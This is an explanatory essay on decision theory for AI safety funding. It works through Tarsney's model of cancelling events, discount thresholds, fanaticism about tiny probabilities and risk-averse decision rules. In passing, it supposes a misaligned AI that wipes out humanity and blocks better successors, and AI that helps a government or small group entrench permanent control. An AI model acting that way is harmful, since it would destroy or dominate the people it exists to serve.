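Suppose humanity is alive in a thousand years only because of the research grant. The grant could still stop making a difference in two ways. Humanity may die out from some other cause, which is background risk. Or, without the grant, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere, and from then on there would have been a civilisation either way.

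Tarsney calls both kinds "exogenous nullifying events" and gives them a combined yearly rate, r. The chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), so r works as a discount rate on the grant's later benefits. This rate is probably below 1 percent a year and could be almost zero.

The effects of smaller achievements can be cancelled in the same way. If one laboratory finds a safety technique that another would have found two years later, the first laboratory's discovery makes a difference for only those two years.

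The goal in an AI version of the test should be narrower, namely a civilisation whose members live good lives. Tarsney's grant aims to keep some intelligent civilisation in existence, and a misaligned AI that wiped out humanity might count as one. A hostile AI might also prevent any better successor from appearing, which would make the catastrophe more lasting and preventing it more valuable. In a detailed 2022 critique of Tarsney's paper, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry add that a civilisation with aligned AI would probably face fewer extinction events.

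### The inputs

Tarsney chooses most inputs to be unfavourable to the research grant. The paper assumes that if humanity spent all its working time for a thousand years on preventing its own extinction, its chance of surviving those years would rise by one percentage point. Five billion people would work 10^16 hours in that time. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of the total, so the grant raises the chance of survival by two trillionths of a percentage point, or p = 2 × 10^(−14).

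This is probably far too low, because the first efforts against a neglected danger should achieve more than the average effort. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity estimates imply between 6 × 10^(−14) and 8 × 10^(−10) per million dollars. Benjamin Todd's estimate that $100 billion could lower extinction risk by one percentage point implies 10^(−7).

The expected value of the grant is

p × ∫ v(t) × e^(−rt) dt,

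where v(t) is the value of civilisation in year t, counted from a thousand years after the grant.

In the steady-state model, people stay on Earth and produce 6 billion QALYs a year for up to 500 million years. The grant is worth 0.00012 QALYs for each year its effect lasts. It beats the health grant only if that effect lasts more than 83 million years on average, which requires r to be below about 0.000000012 a year.

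In the cubic growth model, people start settling other stars a thousand years from now and spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. The average star supports 300 million people. The settled volume grows with the cube of time, so after 10,000 years of expansion there are about 92,000 settled stars with 28 trillion inhabitants. In this model, the research grant is the better choice if r is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3 percent a century.

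The table gives the value of the research grant as a multiple of the health grant.

| Yearly rate of cancelling events | People stay on Earth | People spread through space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

(One passage in the paper gives a figure ten times as high for the last entry, but the formula supports the one shown here.)

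### Why the thresholds differ ten-thousandfold

If people stay on Earth, halving r doubles the grant's value, because its effect lasts twice as long. If they spread through space, the effect also reaches a civilisation about eight times as large, so halving r multiplies the value by about 16. (The integral of e^(−rt) is 1/r, and that of t³e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴.) This relationship weakens once people have settled the whole Milky Way and have to cross the emptier space beyond it.

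The Earth-bound threshold is so strict that natural disasters alone could exceed it. The long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests only that their yearly risk is below about 1 in 870,000. But the threshold depends heavily on the pessimistic inputs. If the grant reduced the risk by 10^(−10) and Earth supported a hundred times as much value as today, the grant would come out ahead at any cancellation rate below 0.6 percent a year.

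Friedman and colleagues object that the model lets nothing cancel the grant's effect for the first thousand years, while a sceptic doubts that the effect will last that long. In principle p covers this, because it is the change in the chance of surviving the whole thousand years. But a funder who starts from an estimate of this century's AI risk has to adjust p for the risk in later centuries. If each later century carries a 20 percent risk, humanity has a 13 percent chance of surviving the next nine. Cutting p to 13 percent of its value lowers the space threshold only from 0.000135 to about 0.00008 a year. On Earth, the research grant would then lose even if nothing cancelled its effect after the first thousand years.

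The rate also affects the choice between long-term projects. Tarsney expects reforms of institutions or values to be easier for later generations to undo than humanity's survival. If such a reform faces a cancelling rate of 1 in 1,000 and survival faces 1 in 100,000, the same change in probability is worth about 100 million times as much for survival as for the reform in the space model. This assumes that the reform and survival are equally valuable while they last, and that reforms stay easy to undo, which might not be true if a government could use AI to entrench itself.

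### Uncertainty about the hazard

Nobody knows r, and using its average understates humanity's chance of survival. Suppose a yearly hazard is equally likely to be zero or 10 percent. Humanity's chance of surviving 50 years is 100 percent in the first case and 0.5 percent in the second, or about 50 percent overall. At the average hazard of 5 percent, it would be only 8 percent. Survival is also evidence about the hazard, so anyone still alive after 50 years should be more than 99 percent sure that it is zero.

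The economist Martin Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, applied the same reasoning to interest rates. What needs averaging is the discount factor, the present value of a later dollar:

A(t) = p₁e^(−r₁t) + p₂e^(−r₂t) + …

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the different rates. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent, a dollar due in 100 years is worth 37 cents today at 1 percent and less than a tenth of a cent at 7 percent. The average value is 18 cents, which corresponds to a single rate of 1.7 percent, well below the 4 percent average of the two rates. Over 400 years the equivalent rate falls to about 1.2 percent, and it approaches 1 percent over longer periods.

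Economists later disagreed about whether to average present values or future values, because averaging future values favours the highest rate instead of the lowest. Freeman (2010) sided with Weitzman, showing that averaging future values can lead to rejecting projects that make people better off. This problem doesn't arise with hazard rates, because averaging the chances of survival is ordinary probability.

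The argument requires the hazard to stay the same from year to year. If it were instead chosen at random each year, as either zero or 10 percent, humanity's odds of surviving 50 years would be 8 percent. The argument also applies only to background risk, since AI safety work has nothing to prevent in futures where AI was never dangerous.

Tarsney allows for uncertainty by setting minimum probabilities that a reasonable person should accept. One is a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity spreads through space. Another is a 1 in 1,000 chance that, if it does, r is at most 1 in a million. These two possibilities alone make the research grant worth about 47 times the health grant.

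Uncertainty about r strengthens the case for the research grant much less if people stay on Earth. With Tarsney's other inputs, the research grant is then worth at most six times as much as the health grant, so a donor needs at least a one in six chance that r is close to zero to favor the research grant. In the space model, a 1 in 47 million chance that r is 1 in a million is enough.

### Enormous payoffs at tiny probabilities

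The 47-fold advantage depends on a 1 in a million chance of a stable civilisation in space and a 2 × 10^(−14) chance that the grant makes a difference. Multiplied together, these give 2 × 10^(−20), or 1 in 50 billion billion. Similarly, in a later paper by Weitzman on climate change, even an infinitesimal chance that the discount rate is near zero can make the expected harm very large.

Tarsney also considers a one in a million chance that each star could support 10^25 people, mostly as computer simulations. This raises the advantage to at least 158 billion, assuming that the less extreme outcomes are not bad on average. Friedman and colleagues reply that huge civilisations could also be full of suffering. If terrible civilisations of that size were 90 percent as likely as wonderful ones, nine tenths of the gain would disappear. If they were more likely than wonderful ones, preventing extinction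 would do harm on average. Friedman and colleagues still think the good futures probably outweigh the bad.

Preventing extinction may also do little to bring about the best futures. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* argues that it probably makes slightly better worlds more likely, not astronomically valuable ones. This objection is stronger for AI and war than for natural disasters. A civilisation that barely avoided one disaster may be unusually fragile, but a narrow escape from an asteroid, for example, would not make later success less likely.

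For many AI safety projects, the dispute about tiny probabilities may not matter. Friedman and colleagues note that extinction would deprive 7 billion people of about 40 years of life each, or 280 billion QALYs in total (they mistakenly write 28 billion). A grant that lowers the risk by 10^(−7) is therefore worth 28,000 QALYs to people alive today, nearly three times as much as the health grant, whereas at Tarsney's p it would be worth two days of one person's life.

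A $1 million grant breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 1 in 28 million. Suppose, as in an earlier illustration of national spending, that each doubling of a $1 billion yearly budget removes 5 percent of a 1 percent AI risk. An extra $1 million, spread over ten years, would then lower the risk by about 1 in 14 million, about twice the break-even amount. Nobody has measured that effect, but a funder who accepts the estimate can justify the grant without counting benefits in the distant future.

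### Whether to follow expected value

Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that, over a long series of decisions, nearly everyone would prefer to consistently choose the option with the highest expected value. This is a good reason for a large foundation to make many grants that each have a 1 percent chance of success. It is a weak reason to make grants that each have a 2 × 10^(−20) chance, because even a million of them, costing $1 trillion, would almost certainly achieve nothing.

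Another argument is that refusing all long shots leads to contradictions. Suppose someone will always accept a 1 percent relative cut in the chance of a benefit if the benefit becomes a thousand times as large. About 4,600 such trades turn a certain benefit into a 1 in 10^20 chance of a far larger one. If the person still prefers the original certainty, their preferences go in a circle. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) reaches a related result from three plausible principles: preferences should not go in circles, a minimal form of dominance holds, and any outcome could be better or worse. For people who dislike extreme gambles, Tarsney recommends a middle position in which they need not always accept or always reject such gambles.

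But someone who accepts any probability, however small, has no reason to stop at space travel. Friedman and colleagues point out that a stranger's promise of unimaginable happiness in return for your wallet could then outweigh every charity. An equally serious practical problem is that nobody can tell a probability of 10^(−20) from one of 10^(−23), and the decision may depend on the difference. The probability that the grant does harm could also be larger than either.

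*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) offers a way to decide when a long shot is optional. One option is clearly better than another if it stochastically dominates it, meaning that for every level of total value in the world, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some levels it is more likely. A long shot rarely passes this test on its own, but it can pass once we include our uncertainty about how much value the world contains regardless of our choice.

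Assuming a bell-like distribution with exponential tails, the spread of that uncertainty has to exceed roughly the value of the safe option divided by the long shot's chance of success. For 10,000 QALYs and a chance of 2 × 10^(−20), the required spread is 5 × 10^23 QALYs, or about 8,000 years of a fully settled Milky Way. Someone could easily be that uncertain if they think other galaxies may be full of happy civilisations, but not if they count only people on Earth. Tarsney thinks we are probably uncertain enough to have to choose the research grant, but calls the conclusion fragile.

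Expected value is therefore a good guide when a donor has some evidence for the probability and many similar decisions to make. At a probability of 10^(−20), neither condition holds, and a donor who chooses the health grant is not making a mistake.

### What risk-averse rules recommend

If a funder ignores probabilities below some cut-off, the result depends on how the funder groups the spending. Suppose the cut-off is 1 in a million. On Todd's estimate, a $1 million grant has a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing extinction, so the funder rejects it. But a $100 billion programme made up of 100,000 such grants has a 1 percent chance, so it passes. A funder who uses a cut-off should therefore apply it to the whole field's effort.

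Another approach caps how valuable any future can be. Baker (2024) discusses this in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* as one of several ways to stop tiny probabilities from dominating decisions. With Tarsney's p, the research grant can be the better choice only if the cap is higher than the value of 83 million years of the present world, compared with 17 years using Todd's estimate.

Risk-weighted expected utility instead gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. In the version that Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, describe, each outcome's weight is

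R(chance of this outcome or better) − R(chance of something better).

If R(x) = x, this is ordinary expected value. If R(x) = x², the rule is moderately risk-averse.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, uses a rule of this kind to conclude that, with enough risk aversion, hastening extinction can look better than preventing it. Work that prevents extinction also makes a long miserable future slightly more likely, because humanity might survive under a cruel oligarchy. *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?*, the 2024 version of the argument, adds that morality requires a risk-averse rule.

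The values and probabilities in this example are invented. A project to prevent extinction moves 0.6 percentage points of probability from extinction to the other futures, divided in Pettigrew's proportions. A second project moves 0.1 points from the long miserable future to the long happy one.

| Future | Value | Probability now | After preventing extinction | After preventing misery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
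| Long and happy | 100 | 10% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Middling | 10 | 40% | 40.2% | 40% |
| Extinction | 0 | 45% | 44.4% | 45% |
| Long and miserable | −100 | 5% | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| Change in expected value | | | +0.22 | +0.20 |
| Change in risk-weighted value | | | −0.08 | +0.22 |

Expected value slightly favours preventing extinction, but the risk-averse rule treats that project as harmful and favours preventing misery. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh likewise argue, against Pettigrew, that a risk-averse person should work directly on the threats that could make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism. Trying to cause extinction would probably involve war or dangerous AI, and could bring about the miserable future instead. They also doubt that we should adopt the risk attitudes of future people, since our choices affect who those people will be.

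Risk aversion can also strengthen the case for preventing extinction. According to Pettigrew, the philosopher Lara Buchak, who developed this decision theory, concludes that we should avert extinction before improving present health, but improve present health before trying to make a good future wonderful. They differ largely because extinction is the worst outcome in Buchak's comparison and a middling one in Pettigrew's. An AI safety funder therefore has to judge how likely humanity is to survive in misery, and whether a project makes that more likely.

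Some donors instead want to avoid the risk that their own money will achieve nothing, and they will nearly always choose the health grant. Avoiding that risk is a poor rule for a field with many funders. If each of 1,000 funders turns down an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a disaster, together they give up a 63 percent chance. *Better difference-making views* adds that such donors may end up doing nothing, because almost any project could backfire.

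In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a 2024 talk on Rethink Priorities' research, Clatterbuck reported that different attitudes to risk often favour different projects against existential risk, though they agree on some. AI safety work is most likely to be favoured under several of these attitudes if it has a realistic chance of preventing a disaster within the lifetimes of people alive today and does not make it easier for a small group to seize permanent control.
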